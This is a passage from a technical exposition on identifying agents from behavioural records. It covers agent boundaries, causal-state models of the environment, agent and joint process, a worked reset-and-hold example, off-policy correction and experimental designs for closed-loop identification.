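| Transfer entropy, environment to agent | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Mean synergistic coefficient | 0 | 0.47 |
| Integrated information Φ | 0.67 | 1.06 |

The transfer entropies fall slightly because each side's own record now contains some information about the flips on the other side, so the other side's history adds less.

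### Two readings of a high coefficient

A high mean coefficient may be an artefact of the recording, or it may reflect dynamics that belong to the two sides jointly, and the coefficient alone is not enough to tell which. Rosas and colleagues mention both possibilities and associate joint dynamics with emergent phenomena.

Slow sampling can create artefacts. Suppose Y holds a bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step, and X copies Y's previous value. The mean coefficient is zero if every step is logged, but H(0.18) − H(0.1) = 0.21 bits if only every second step is logged, because a flip in the missing step reaches both sides before the next entry. One can check for this by sampling faster and seeing whether the coefficient falls towards zero. The comparison should be in bits per second, since less happens in a shorter step and the coefficient per step can fall even when the two sides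 do share an event.

The coefficient can be low when the sampling is too slow. If the flips in the ring are independent, the coefficient is zero even in a log of every second step, because each value is copied to only one place. Yet the blanket in that log is twice as large as it should be.

An unrecorded common cause has the same effect as slow sampling. If a voltmeter registers the surge before it flips m and e, adding its readings to the history reduces the coefficient to zero. A reading that arrives in the same step as the flips does not help, because the histories do not yet include it. An analyst should recompute every term after adding variables. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *Causal conditioning and instantaneous coupling in causality graphs*, show that a standard decomposition into transfer and instantaneous terms, valid for two processes, no longer holds when the analysis conditions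 on other processes.

Some shared events remain after both checks. For example, a cell loses a random number of molecules through its membrane in each interval, and its surroundings gain exactly that number. Faster sampling does not separate the loss from the gain, and no earlier variable may determine the number. The blanket still captures how each side's past affects the other, but a model that updates the two sides independently at each step would get the exchange wrong.

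### Comparing candidate boundaries

An analyst who is unsure where the agent ends can compare several splits:

1. List candidates, using whatever is known about the system, such as which parts move together.
2. Estimate the mean coefficient and the two transfer entropies for each. With limited data, estimates of the coefficient tend to be too high, so compare them with estimates from simulated records in which the two sides step independently.
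3. Where the coefficient is high, sample faster or record more variables. Set the split aside if the coefficient stays high.
4. Among the remaining splits, compare the sizes of the blankets and of the models on either side.

For the last step, Barnett and Crutchfield suggest using the epsilon-machine of the whole record to build a transducer for every division of the recorded variables into inputs and outputs, then choosing the best one by parsimony or prior knowledge. They describe this in a single paragraph, without an algorithm or a test.

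The ring shows the limits of such a comparison. Its four bits can be split in seven ways. With the shared flip, the four splits that separate m from e have a mean coefficient of 0.47 bits, and the three that keep them together have zero. The example's original split, {m, a} against {e, s}, is among the four that score badly. One of the three splits with a zero coefficient sets {m, e} against {a, s}, but all four bits then cross the boundary at every step, so the blanket simplifies nothing. The other two isolate a single bit, a or s, as an agent with no private memory.

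With independent flips, all seven splits score zero. Parsimony favors the three even splits, which each need 8 states in total across the two transducers, over the four that isolate one bit, which each need 10. Blanket size then rules out {m, e} against {a, s}. The remaining two splits, {m, a} against {e, s} and {m, s} against {a, e}, tie on every such measure because rotating the ring by one place turns one into the other. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as which bits are inside the robot's casing.

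The number of possible splits is a practical obstacle, because each split needs two transducers. Each of n variables can go on either side of the boundary, which gives 2ⁿ assignments. Swapping the sides gives the same split, and one split leaves a side empty, so 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 remain. That is 511 splits for ten variables, 524,287 for twenty, and about 563 trillion for fifty.

Beck and Ramstead note that even finding fixed Markov blankets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their labelling algorithm avoids enumeration by fitting a single model that favours simple overall dynamics. On Newton's cradle, it often reached one of two reasonable solutions. In the more common one, the swinging balls were the object and the still balls were the environment. In the other, the still balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. *Design, Cups, and Blankets*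 (2026) points out that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do.

### Other criteria for where an agent ends

A low coefficient shows that a system separates cleanly into two interacting parts. Two pendulums joined by a spring can meet this standard, although neither has a goal. If the log contains both angles and both velocities, and independent gusts of air disturb each pendulum, the coefficient is close to zero at a high sampling rate. In a deterministic system with a complete record, every possible split scores zero because the histories leave no uncertainty. Other criteria require more than separability.

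*The information theory of individuality* (David Krakauer and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a collection of parts that carries information about itself forward in time. If S is the candidate's state and E the environment's, the organismal score is I(next S; S), the information that the candidate's present state gives about its next one. The colonial score, I(next S; S | E), is the information that the candidate's present state adds when the environment's present state is known. The paper's model gives S and E separate update rules, which makes the synergistic coefficient zero by assumption, so the scores address a different question from the one Rosas and colleagues ask.

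The organismal score differs between splits of the ring that have the same coefficient. With independent flips, {m, a} scores 0.53 bits because a copies m, while {m, e} scores zero because neither bit copies the other. But larger candidates have an advantage. The score per bit is 0 for a single bit, 0.27 for two neighbours, 0.35 for three and 0.53 for the whole ring, so the highest-scoring candidate has no environment.

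In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025), Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues applied the organismal score to a simulated ecosystem with 1,024 possible species. They scored 10,000 combinations for each group size and adjusted the scores for group size. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. Single species scored higher at mutation rates of 0.042 and 0.045, near the point where stable populations disappear. The best boundary can therefore depend on the conditions, although this result comes from a simulation and a sample of the possible groups.

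For agents whose extent changes over time, such as gliders, Biehl and Polani start with an entity-set, a list of the patterns in space and time that count as entities. The ordinary perception-action loop with fixed variables is a special case of this approach. Choosing the entity-set is the hard part of drawing the boundary, and it still needs a separate criterion. Their definition also counts purely random events as actions unless the entity-set or a later account of goals excludes them.

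The remaining proposals require interventions. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) starts from the problem of telling exact copies apart. Their contents are identical, but disturbing one need not affect the other. The paper proves that two deterministic systems can produce identical runs and still contain different individuals, so passive observation cannot always identify the individuals. It calls a region autonomous if disturbances inside it reach some later region in full, while disturbances to a surrounding collar barely reach that later region. In some systems, this test favours no particular boundary. For example, in a grid where each cell takes the parity of its four neighbours, all regions of the same shape get the same score.

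*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right, moves as intended with probability 0.75, and finds cheese on the right with probability 0.9. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, the mouse changes its choice, provided it has a chance to learn this. A rock that happens to block a pipe does not adapt when the pipe widens.

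The thermostat also fails this criterion, because it keeps its old switching rule if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process pass when treated as one system. The same holds for many artificial agents, because their policy is fixed after training and only the training process adapts. Under this criterion, an agent's boundary may have to include the process that made it.

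The method of Kenton and colleagues changes one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and does the same to the rules that govern the variables. It uses the responses to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives behind them. The proof that it identifies them correctly assumes that agents choose optimally and that the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm assumes some variables represent agents' utilities. The analyst also has to choose the variables beforehand, so the method can classify candidate variables but cannot find them in a raw recording.

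## Choosing which part of the loop to model

Once a boundary is in place, an analyst can use the record of actions and observations to model the environment channel, the agent channel or the joint process. Baltieri and colleagues argue that this choice comes before the usual choice of which variables a model should predict. In their main example, the environment model has infinitely many states, the agent model has three and the joint model has five.

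### Three relations on the same histories

Take two histories, h and h′, and call the next step step 1. Each step consists of an action followed by an observation. The two histories belong to the same causal state when the following probabilities agree:

- Environment channel: P(o₁ o₂ … | a₁ a₂ …, h) = P(o₁ o₂ … | a₁ a₂ …, h′), for every sequence of future actions.
- Agent channel: P(a₂ a₃ … | o₁ o₂ …, h) = P(a₂ a₃ … | o₁ o₂ …, h′), for every sequence of future observations.
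- Joint process: P(a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … | h) = P(a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ … | h′).

In the first two relations, someone outside the loop supplies the future inputs one at a time, so those inputs give no evidence about what came before them. The agent relation starts with a₂ because Baltieri and colleagues treat each observation as an input and the next action as the response to it.

Each relation suits a different practical question. The environment model is needed to predict how a room would respond to a new heating schedule, and the agent model to predict how the same thermostat would behave in a draughty building. The joint model forecasts next week's log assuming nobody changes anything, which is enough to raise an alarm when the heater fails.

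*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) models only the environment, with the aim of building simulated worlds for testing AI agents before deployment. Such a world has to return realistic outcomes for any sequence of actions, because its designers do not know what the agent will try. The three-way scheme extends this earlier framework beyond the environment.

The joint model is also the hardest to reuse. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that grouping histories by their joint future requires a particular input process, whereas a channel's states do not depend on one. In a closed loop, the agent is the environment's input process, so replacing the agent invalidates the joint model but not the environment model.

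### The reset-and-hold example

The environment contains one hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by a fair coin flip, and action 1 leaves it unchanged. After either action, a sensor reports the bit incorrectly with probability η, where 0 < η < 1/2. The figures below use η = 0.1.

The agent is a controller with three modes:

- In mode α it resets, then moves to β whatever the sensor reports.
- In mode β it holds. It moves to γ if the sensor then reports 1 and returns to α if the sensor reports 0.
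- In mode γ it holds again, then returns to α.

The controller resets, holds once, holds a second time only if the first hold produced a 1, and starts over. A stretch of the record, written as action-observation pairs, might be 01 11 11 00 10. The first three pairs are a cycle with two holds, and the last two are a cycle with one.

**The environment has infinitely many causal states.** An observer can compute p, the probability that the bit is 1, from the history. Just after a reset, before the sensor reports, p is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, a report of 1 multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by (1 − η)/η, which is 9 here, and a report of 0 divides them by 9. A hold does not change the bit, so each further report multiplies or divides the odds again. If k is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s reported since the last reset, including the report made at the reset, the odds are 9ᵏ.

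If the next action is a hold, the probability of observing 1 is

η + (1 − 2η)p = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This increases with p, so two histories with different values of k give different forecasts for a hold and belong to different causal states. The environment relation covers every sequence of actions, including arbitrarily long runs of holds, so k can be any whole number. For k = 1, 2 and 3 the forecasts are 0.820, 0.890 and 0.899. They approach 0.9 without reaching it. (As in the float-and-reset environment, the mechanism behind these states is small, here a single hidden bit.)

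The agent has three states. Given the observations, the controller's mode determines every later action, so the three modes need at most three states. They need no fewer because each mode leads to a different rule for a₂, the action that follows the next observation o₁. From α, a₂ is always 1, from γ it is always 0, and from β it equals o₁. Although the modes are internal to the controller, the last two steps of the record are enough to work out the present one.

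**The joint process has five states.** The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so forecasting the record requires only the mode and, in the two holding modes, the value of p. After a reset, p is 0.9 or 0.1. If a 1 follows the first hold, p rises from 0.9 to 0.988 or from 0.1 to 0.5. If a 0 follows, the controller resets and the value of p no longer matters. The digits in the state names below are the observations since the reset.

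| Joint state | Next action | p | Chance of observing 1 | Next state after a 1 | Next state after a 0 | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | reset | varies | 0.5 | β1 | β0 | 0.4 |
| β1 | hold | 0.9 | 0.82 | γ11 | α | 0.2 |
| β0 | hold | 0.1 | 0.18 | γ01 | α | 0.2 |
| γ11 | hold | 0.988 | 0.89 | α | α | 0.164 |
| γ01 | hold | 0.5 | 0.5 | α | α | 0.036 |

No two of these states can merge. Only α leads to a reset. The two β states give different chances of a 1, as do the two γ states. A β state can lead to another hold, whereas a γ state always leads to a reset.

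The long-run share of time spent in each state follows from the average length of a cycle. Every cycle has one reset and one first hold. The first hold produces a 1 with probability 0.82 or 0.18, and the two cases are equally common, so half of all cycles have a second hold. The average cycle therefore lasts 2.5 steps, and α takes up 1/2.5 = 0.4 of the time. The two β states take up 0.2 each. The share of γ11 is 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.164, and the share of γ01 is 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036. The entropy of these five shares is the statistical complexity of the joint process, about 2.06 bits.

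### How the three sets of states overlap

In this example, neither the joint model's states nor the environment model's states are a refinement of the other's, even though the joint model predicts the observations as well as the actions. The controller can arrive in α with k equal to −2, −1, 0, 1 or 3. These are five different causal states of the environment, but the joint model merges them because a reset is about to erase the difference. The joint model also separates some histories that the environment model merges. A history with k = 1 may be in β1 or in α, and the controller will act differently in each case.

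The amounts of stored information also differ. Under this controller, the environment visits only six of its causal states, k = −2 to 3, and the entropy of their long-run distribution is about 2.50 bits. The joint process stores less, 2.06 bits, although predicting both sides of the loop seems like the larger task. The agent's three states store 1.52 bits.

Under an extra condition, the separate models do limit the size of the joint one. The condition is that the environment's causal state and the agent's causal state, taken as a pair, predict the future record as well as the whole history does:

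P(future record | h) = P(future record | environment state, agent state).

Baltieri and colleagues also require that the two models use matching alphabets and timing, that the joint process is stationary, and that the pairs have well-defined transitions. Each joint state is then a group of pairs that actually occur, which gives

joint states ≤ pairs that occur ≤ environment states × agent states.

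For the reset-and-hold system, the product is infinite and therefore uninformative. The middle number is more useful, since only nine pairs occur. Five of them have the controller in α, and there is one for each of the other four joint states. Merging the five α pairs into one leaves the five joint states.

The condition can fail in a simple system where the environment returns a fair coin flip whatever the agent does, and the agent repeats each observation as its next action. The environment has one causal state. The agent also has one under the relation above, because a₂ = o₁ regardless of the history. But the joint process has two, because the last observation in the history determines a₁. The product of the separate counts is therefore 1, while the joint count is 2. Both separate models omit the observation that the agent has received but not yet acted on. If the analyst counts it as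 part of the agent's memory, the agent has two states and the bound holds again.

### Models restricted to what the coupling produces

Barnett and Crutchfield define a channel for every possible input sequence and leave out "partial channels", which are defined for only some sequences. A record from a fixed agent and environment gives only a partial channel. For instance, a hold never occurs in mode α in the reset-and-hold record. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a support-restricted environment model, which covers the continuations the coupled system can produce and marks the rest as unsupported.

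An action a has support after history h if the joint process gives it positive probability there. For such an action, the restricted model uses the ordinary conditional probability

P(o | a, h) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h).

For any other action, the model outputs a special symbol, ⊥, and moves to a sink state, where every later query also returns ⊥. It processes a sequence of actions one step at a time and enters the sink at the first action without support. The restricted agent model is the same with actions and observations swapped.

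Three theorems connect the restricted environment model to the joint model.

By Theorem 16, two histories in the same joint state are also in the same restricted environment state. The joint state determines the probability of every next action-observation pair, so it determines which actions have nonzero probability and the probability of each observation that follows them. Since the joint model is unifilar, any pair that occurs takes both histories to the same next joint state, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. The restricted environment states are therefore groups of joint states, plus the sink. If the joint model has n states, the restricted environment model has at most n + 1.

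Theorem 17 gives the transitions. An action's effect in a restricted state can be computed from any joint state in its group, and every member gives the same result. Dividing the probability of each pair containing the action by the action's total probability gives the probability of that pair given the action. Each pair leads to a next joint state, and the group containing that joint state is the next restricted state. Theorem 18 combines these results to show that the joint model determines the whole restricted environment model, which can therefore be computed without returning to the data.

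The division in Theorem 17 removes the agent's preferences. Suppose the controller in state β1 reset a quarter of the time instead of always holding. The joint model would give the pair "hold, then observe 1" a probability of 0.75 × 0.82 = 0.615. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.82, the same value as for the original controller. The only information about the agent's preferences left in the restricted model is which actions the agent never takes.

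Because of this, the restricted model can be smaller than the joint one. For example, suppose the environment again returns coin flips and the agent repeats its last action with probability 0.7. The joint model must remember the last action, so it has two states. Both actions always have support and neither affects the coin, so the restricted environment model has one state besides the sink.

In the reset-and-hold system, no states merge in this way. A hold leads to the sink from α but not from the other states. The two β states give different chances of observing 1 after a hold, as do the two γ states. Two holds in a row from a β state can produce two ordinary observations, but from a γ state the second hold leads to the sink. The restricted environment model therefore has five ordinary states plus the sink, whereas the unrestricted model has infinitely many.

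The restricted agent model has four states: the three modes and the sink. The noisy sensor can produce any sequence of observations, so no query in this example leads to the sink, but the definition still includes it.

The reduction from infinitely many states to six depends on some action sequences having probability exactly zero. Suppose the controller takes the wrong action once in a million steps and otherwise follows its usual cycle. Every sequence of actions now has positive probability, so the restricted environment model has infinitely many states, and by Theorem 16 so does the joint model. The statistical complexity of the joint process rises from 2.06 to about 2.81 bits, because an optimal predictor in α must now remember k in case a hold follows. Yet a record of a few thousand steps would almost certainly contain no wrong action. A state count or complexity inferred from such a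 record could therefore be far from the true value because of rare behaviour that the record doesn't include.

### What a compact model leaves out

An analyst who fitted the five-state model to a long reset-and-hold record could forecast the rest of the record as well as its history allows. But the model would be a poor guide to the environment under another controller. If someone forced a hold in α, the chance of observing 1 would be from 0.11 to 0.90, depending on k, which the joint state does not contain. The record also could not rule out that a third hold in a row destroys the sensor, because this controller never holds three times in a row.

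The same can happen on the agent's side. With η = 0.1, noise in the environment makes the agent easier to identify, because the record shows how the controller responds to every sequence of observations. With a perfect sensor, each hold would repeat the report made at the reset, so the record would fit two different controllers. One decides whether to hold a second time using the report from the first hold, and the other using the report from the reset. These controllers would behave differently with a noisy sensor.

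Robot learning has a version of this problem. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, examines systems that learn from demonstrations to predict what will happen next and then infer the action that goes with that future. This looks like planning. But if y is the predicted future, averaging over the predictions gives

Σ P(y | h) × P(a | h, y) = P(a | h),

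which is just the demonstrator's own probability of taking action a. A system of this kind therefore models the joint process and, used in the ordinary way, reproduces the demonstrator's policy. To improve on the demonstrator, a system has to compare the consequences of different actions, and the joint distribution gives those only for actions with support.

Yu also constructs a family of two-action environments in which every learner that relies on records alone, even unlimited records, does worse than the best policy in at least one environment. One informative trial of a chosen action can be enough for a learner to match the best policy.

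Support is necessary but not sufficient for reading an action's effects from a record. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) lists two separate conditions and illustrates both with boats. The first is support, which means that the logged actions cover the ones in question. It fails if someone asks about a hard turn and the autopilot never turned hard. The second is that the logged actions depend only on information available to the model, plus independent randomness. It fails if a skipper feels the current and steers against it, but the log doesn't record the current.

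A change to the reset-and-hold controller shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the controller has private access to the hidden bit, and holds when the bit is 1 and resets when it is 0. In the record, the sensor then reports 1 after 90% of holds, even those that come just after a reset at which it reported 0. If an experimenter forced a hold at that point, the sensor would report 1 only 18% of the time. The record does include holds at that point, because the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and Theorem 18 still applies. But the restricted "environment model" it yields would give a probability of 90%, which mixes the effect of holding with the information the controller used to choose the hold.

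An agent can make a similar mistake about its own environment. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze with two goals at the far end. A green or purple signal at the start indicates which goal gives a reward of 1; the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start. Once trained, it can forget the signal without losing any reward, because it takes one route after green and another after purple, so its location reveals the colour.

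Suau and colleagues then tested the agents with a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed them from one route to the other. The agents' average reward fell because they could no longer choose the correct goal, even though every path the ice produced was also possible in the original maze. They had learned a representation that was valid only for the paths their own policy produced.

Suau and colleagues call such a representation π-Markov, where π is the policy. It correctly predicts rewards and transitions for the situations the policy reaches and the actions it takes there. They prove that it never needs more variables than a representation that works everywhere, and sometimes needs fewer. A π-Markov representation resembles a support-restricted model but has no sink state ⊥. When the ice pushed an agent onto the other route, its representation gave an incorrect state that looked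 ordinary, where a support-restricted model would have given ⊥.

Suau and colleagues designed the maze to produce this failure, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, cites five other studies that report evidence of it.

A simple precaution is to list, next to each inferred state, how often each action and observation occurred there. For the reset-and-hold record, the list would show no holds in α and no resets anywhere else. Predicting what the missing actions would do requires an experiment or an assumption about the mechanism.

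## Collecting data that can identify the agent

Even an unlimited record of a closed loop can give wrong answers about the agent or its environment. An analyst may use later actions to predict earlier observations, the loop may never produce the input the analyst wants to study, or the record may omit something that influenced both the agent and the environment. Using only earlier actions to predict each observation avoids the first problem. The other two call for recording more variables or changing what the agent or the environment receives.

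### Predictions that use later actions

In the reset-and-hold example, the controller holds after a reset at which the sensor reported 1, and the sensor then reports 1 again with probability 0.82. An analyst who wants to know what two holds in a row would produce might select only the records in which two holds follow such a reset. In all of these records the first hold produced a 1, because the controller never holds a second time after a 0. The analyst would therefore estimate the probability of a 1 on the first hold as 1 instead of 0.82, and a longer record would not correct the error.

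The same mistake can distort models of the agent. If a rat turns left or right at random, and sees a striped wall after turning one way and a plain wall after turning the other, its turns look perfectly predictable to an analyst who conditions on the wall.

One remedy is to predict each observation only from what came before it, and then multiply. For two 1s in a row this gives

P(1 on first hold) × P(1 on second hold | 1 on first hold) = 0.82 × 0.89 = 0.73,

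whereas the selected records give 0.89. The calculation does not require knowledge of the agent's policy. It does require enough visits to every history involved, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

Another remedy, importance weighting, keeps each record whole and counts it more or less heavily, depending on how probable its actions are under the policy of interest. The weight is a product over the steps of the record:

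w = Π P_new(a_t | h_t) / P_log(a_t | h_t)

Here P_log is the policy that produced the record and P_new is the policy the analyst wants to evaluate. The environment's probabilities are the same under both, so they cancel. For the policy "hold twice", each of the original controller's records has weight 1 if it contains two holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all visits to the starting point gives a weighted frequency of 0.73 for two 1s, as before.

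The average weight is a useful check on the data. It should be 1, but here it is 0.82. The missing 0.18 is the probability that the first hold produces a 0, after which this controller resets instead of holding again. To reduce variance, analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Here that would give 0.73/0.82 = 0.89, repeating the original mistake.

Importance weighting can require a lot of data. Suppose the controller took the wrong action 10% of the time, so that every sequence of actions was possible, and otherwise changed modes as usual. A record with ten holds in a row from the same starting point would have a weight between about 2,100 and 170,000, depending on the observations. All other records would have weight 0, so fewer than one in 2,000 would contribute to the estimate.

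Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, reduce the variance by merging histories that have the same continuations under both policies. Each merged group gets a single weight, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Merging never raises the variance of a single term in the estimate, but this is not guaranteed for the total. The method needs the groups in advance, and an analyst still searching for causal states does not have them.

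The same problem arose in work on predictive state representations, which describe a situation by the success probabilities of tests. In *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009) stress that a test's actions are interventions, so the test concerns what would follow if someone carried them out. Its success probability equals the ordinary conditional probability if the data come from a blind policy, which chooses actions without regard to observations.

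In *Learning predictive state representations using non-blind policies*, Bowling, McCracken and colleagues (2006) observed that most learning algorithms of the time assumed a blind policy, explicitly or implicitly. They gave one correction for known policies and another for unknown policies. They also showed how to compute good exploration policies that react to observations, which significantly reduced the data needed for an accurate model. So data from a reactive policy need not be worse than blind data, provided the analysis accounts for how the policy reacts.

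Later work has not always used these corrections. In *An Efficient, Expressive and Local Minima-free Method for Learning Controlled Dynamical Systems*, Hefny, Downey and Gordon (2017) assume that a blind policy collected the training data. They point out that importance weighting requires knowing the data-collection policy and can make the estimates highly variable, and they leave the case of an unknown reactive policy to future work.

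### Inputs that never occur

Baltieri and colleagues require a sensor error above zero in the reset-and-hold example. If the error is zero, every hold repeats the report made at the reset. The record then contains only two kinds of cycle, 01 11 11 when the bit is 1 and 00 10 when it is 0.

This record fits both the original controller and a reset-based one. The original is hold-based because whether it holds again depends on the report from its first hold. The reset-based controller uses the report from the reset.

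One false observation distinguishes the hold-based controller from the reset-based one. Suppose the sensor reports 1 at the reset, and an experimenter replaces the next report with a 0. The hold-based controller then resets, while the reset-based controller holds again.

Two more rules also fit the record, one that needs both reports to be 1 and one that needs either. Separating all four rules takes both kinds of mismatch:

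| Condition for a second hold | Action after 1, then 0 | Action after 0, then 1 | Causal states of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first hold produced a 1 | Reset | Hold | 3 |
| The reset produced a 1 | Hold | Reset | 3 |
| Both produced a 1 | Reset | Reset | 3 |
| Either produced a 1 | Hold | Hold | 4 |

Parsimony doesn't settle the matter, because three of the four controllers have equally small models.

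In a noisy environment, this experiment happens without intervention. With a sensor error of 0.1, the two reports disagree in 18% of cycles. With an error of 0.001, they disagree about once in 500 cycles, or 1,250 steps, so a short record may contain no mismatches.

The meaning of a response to an impossible input is less clear. A designed controller has a definite rule for such an input, but an animal or a trained network may never have had a reason to develop one. Its response could therefore reflect an accident of its mechanism that plays no part in its ordinary behaviour. The response still belongs to the agent channel, which covers every input sequence.

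### Causes missing from the record

A hidden cause of the agent's actions can make a record misleading even about inputs that appear in it, as with the controller that had private access to the bit. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the simpler example of a game in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. If the recorded player knows where the prize is, a model trained on the record predicts a prize whichever box someone opens.

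The game comes from *Shaking the foundations* (2021), which shows that conditioning on the choice and imposing it lead to the same prediction if the model also observes where the prize is.

A complete record of everything that influenced the inputs gives the same protection, but it does not supply missing inputs. For example, the zero-error record is complete, but an analyst can't use it to tell the four controllers apart. Analysts also can't confirm from a record alone that it is complete.

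Randomised inputs give a stronger guarantee. If an experimenter chooses each input by a coin flip, no other cause, recorded or not, can influence the choice, and every input has a nonzero probability of occurring. The result is still an average over unrecorded differences, so if a test mixes hungry and well-fed animals without recording their hunger, the result may describe neither group.

The experimenter has to randomise different parts of the loop to identify the agent and the environment. Random observations help to identify the agent. Random actions help to identify the environment, but they replace the agent's own choices, so the data contain no information about how it makes them.

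Cutting histories short can leave out a recorded cause, with the same effect as never recording it. Suppose an analyst takes the original reset-and-hold record, with its sensor error of 0.1, and compares the two actions without using the history. The sensor reports 1 after 50% of resets and 61% of holds. Neither action favours 1, but holding appears to because the controller holds for longer when it has just seen a 1, and the analyst has left that observation out. Under a blind policy, both figures would be 50%.

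The recording instrument can also mislead, because a model built from its data describes both the instrument and the system it measures. Under the heading "Inference versus Experimentation", Barnett and Crutchfield ask whether one can split the epsilon-machine of such data into a possibly smaller epsilon-machine for the system and a transducer for the instrument, but they leave the question open. The split can matter a great deal, since the reset-and-hold environment has two causal states when the sensor is perfect and sensor noise makes the number infinite.

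Data for identifying an agent should include the signal the agent actually receives. Suppose the controller in the zero-error example has a perfect sensor, but 5% of the observations in the analyst's log are wrong. Some pairs of reports in the log will then disagree, even though the controller received matching ones. A logged "1, then 0" is equally likely to come from two 1s or two 0s, so a second hold follows half of these pairs, whichever of the four rules the controller uses. The analyst would infer that the controller acts at random when the reports disagree, although it has never received conflicting reports.

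### Choosing a design

An experimenter can often do more than watch. The main options differ in how much control they require:

| Design | What it can identify | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Passive recording | The joint process, and the agent's responses to observation sequences that occur, if the record includes everything the agent receives | Few or no examples of an input; often no sign until conditions change |
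| Random perturbation | The agent's responses to small departures from its usual observations | Different responses to the same history at different perturbation rates |
| Replay of recorded observations | The agent's responses to fixed sequences, including how much they vary | Different behaviour in replay and in the live loop after the same history |
| Simulated environment | The agent's responses to any sequence the simulator can produce | Poor predictions of records from the real environment |
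| Adaptive querying | A complete model of a deterministic agent, given a reset and a limit on its number of states | A new test contradicts the model, or repeated tests give different results |

**Random perturbation** adds a small random signal, known to the experimenter, while the loop keeps running. This matters in engineering because some systems are unstable, unsafe or too costly to operate without feedback (Abdalmoaty and Smith, 2024, *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*).

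A good thermostat, for example, heats most on the coldest days and keeps the room at a nearly constant temperature. An analyst who compares temperature with heating may conclude that the heater does nothing. Let the temperature be y = gu + v, where u is the heating, g is its effect and v is the influence of the weather. The heating is u = f + c, where f is the thermostat's response and c is the random signal. Since c is independent of the weather, its covariances with y and u satisfy

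cov(y, c) = g × cov(u, c),

and dividing one by the other gives g. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses this idea for systems with memory. The feedback may respond to past values of c, but not to the present or future ones.

Another method fits the response of the whole loop to an outside signal. According to *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), this converges to the right answer for linear systems under suitable conditions, but only reduces the bias for nonlinear ones. Agents with switching rules, including the thermostat, are nonlinear, so the linear guarantee does not cover them. Fitting outputs to inputs directly can require a correct model of the noise.

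To study the agent, the experimenter instead perturbs its observations. In the zero-error example, flipping each report with probability 0.05 would produce a mismatch in 9.5% of cycles. A run of 200 cycles would contain about 19 mismatches, split roughly evenly between the two kinds, enough to identify which of the four rules the controller follows. The log must contain the reports after flipping, because the controller receives those.

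**Replay** breaks the loop by delivering a fixed sequence of observations whatever the agent does. Later observations then contain no information about earlier actions, and repeating the sequence measures the agent's randomness. But replay may not give the agent any new inputs. If a replay of the zero-error record starts in step with the controller, it reproduces the original cycles. If it starts one step late, the controller eventually receives the last report of one cycle at its reset and the first report of the next at its hold, and these can disagree.

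An agent may also behave differently because its actions no longer have any effect. An animal that turns its head expects the image to move, and it may stop exploring if the image stays still.

**A simulated environment** can respond to the agent's actions while letting the experimenter control every observation. In the reset-and-hold example, the experimenter could vary the sensor error, deliver mismatches on purpose and restart the controller at any time. However, the agent may respond to cues that aren't part of the design, such as timing or image quality. To check for this, the experimenter can run the simulator with ordinary settings and compare the agent's behaviour with live records before trying unusual inputs.

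### Asking the agent one question at a time

Adaptive querying uses the answers so far to choose the next input, whereas the other designs fix their inputs, or the rule that generates them, in advance. The standard example is L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite-state machines. The learner tries input sequences until the results define a candidate model, then asks whether the model is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, an input sequence on which the model fails, and uses it to find a missing state. Angluin proved that the number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

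The hold-based controller is a small test case. The learner restarts it in mode α for each run, delivers a sequence of observations and records the action after each one. At the start, the action after the next observation is always a hold. After one observation, the next action copies the next observation. After two 1s, the next action is always a reset. These three patterns define three states, and every further sequence the learner tries leads back to one of them. Eight runs of at most four observations each are enough to build this model.

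The reset-based controller shows why the learner needs counterexamples. The controller holds after its first observation, whatever that is, and if the first observation is a 1, it also holds after the second. The learner therefore merges the starting state with the state after one 1. The resulting two-state model predicts that the controller will hold for as long as it receives 1s. Giving the controller three 1s disproves this prediction, because it resets after the third. The learner then separates the merged states and obtains the correct three-state model.

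With a real agent, nobody can tell the experimenter whether the candidate is correct, so the experimenter has to test it for counterexamples. A finite set of tests is enough if the agent's number of states has a known upper bound, but not otherwise. For example, an agent could behave like the three-state controller except after one particular sequence of 20 observations, and there are about a million sequences of that length.

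The learner must repeat each query many times if the agent acts at random. After 100 runs of the same query, an estimated probability near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, so response probabilities of 0.50 and 0.55 would be hard to tell apart. It also needs statistical tests to decide whether two situations match, as do algorithms that estimate states from passive records.

### Resets, learning and drift

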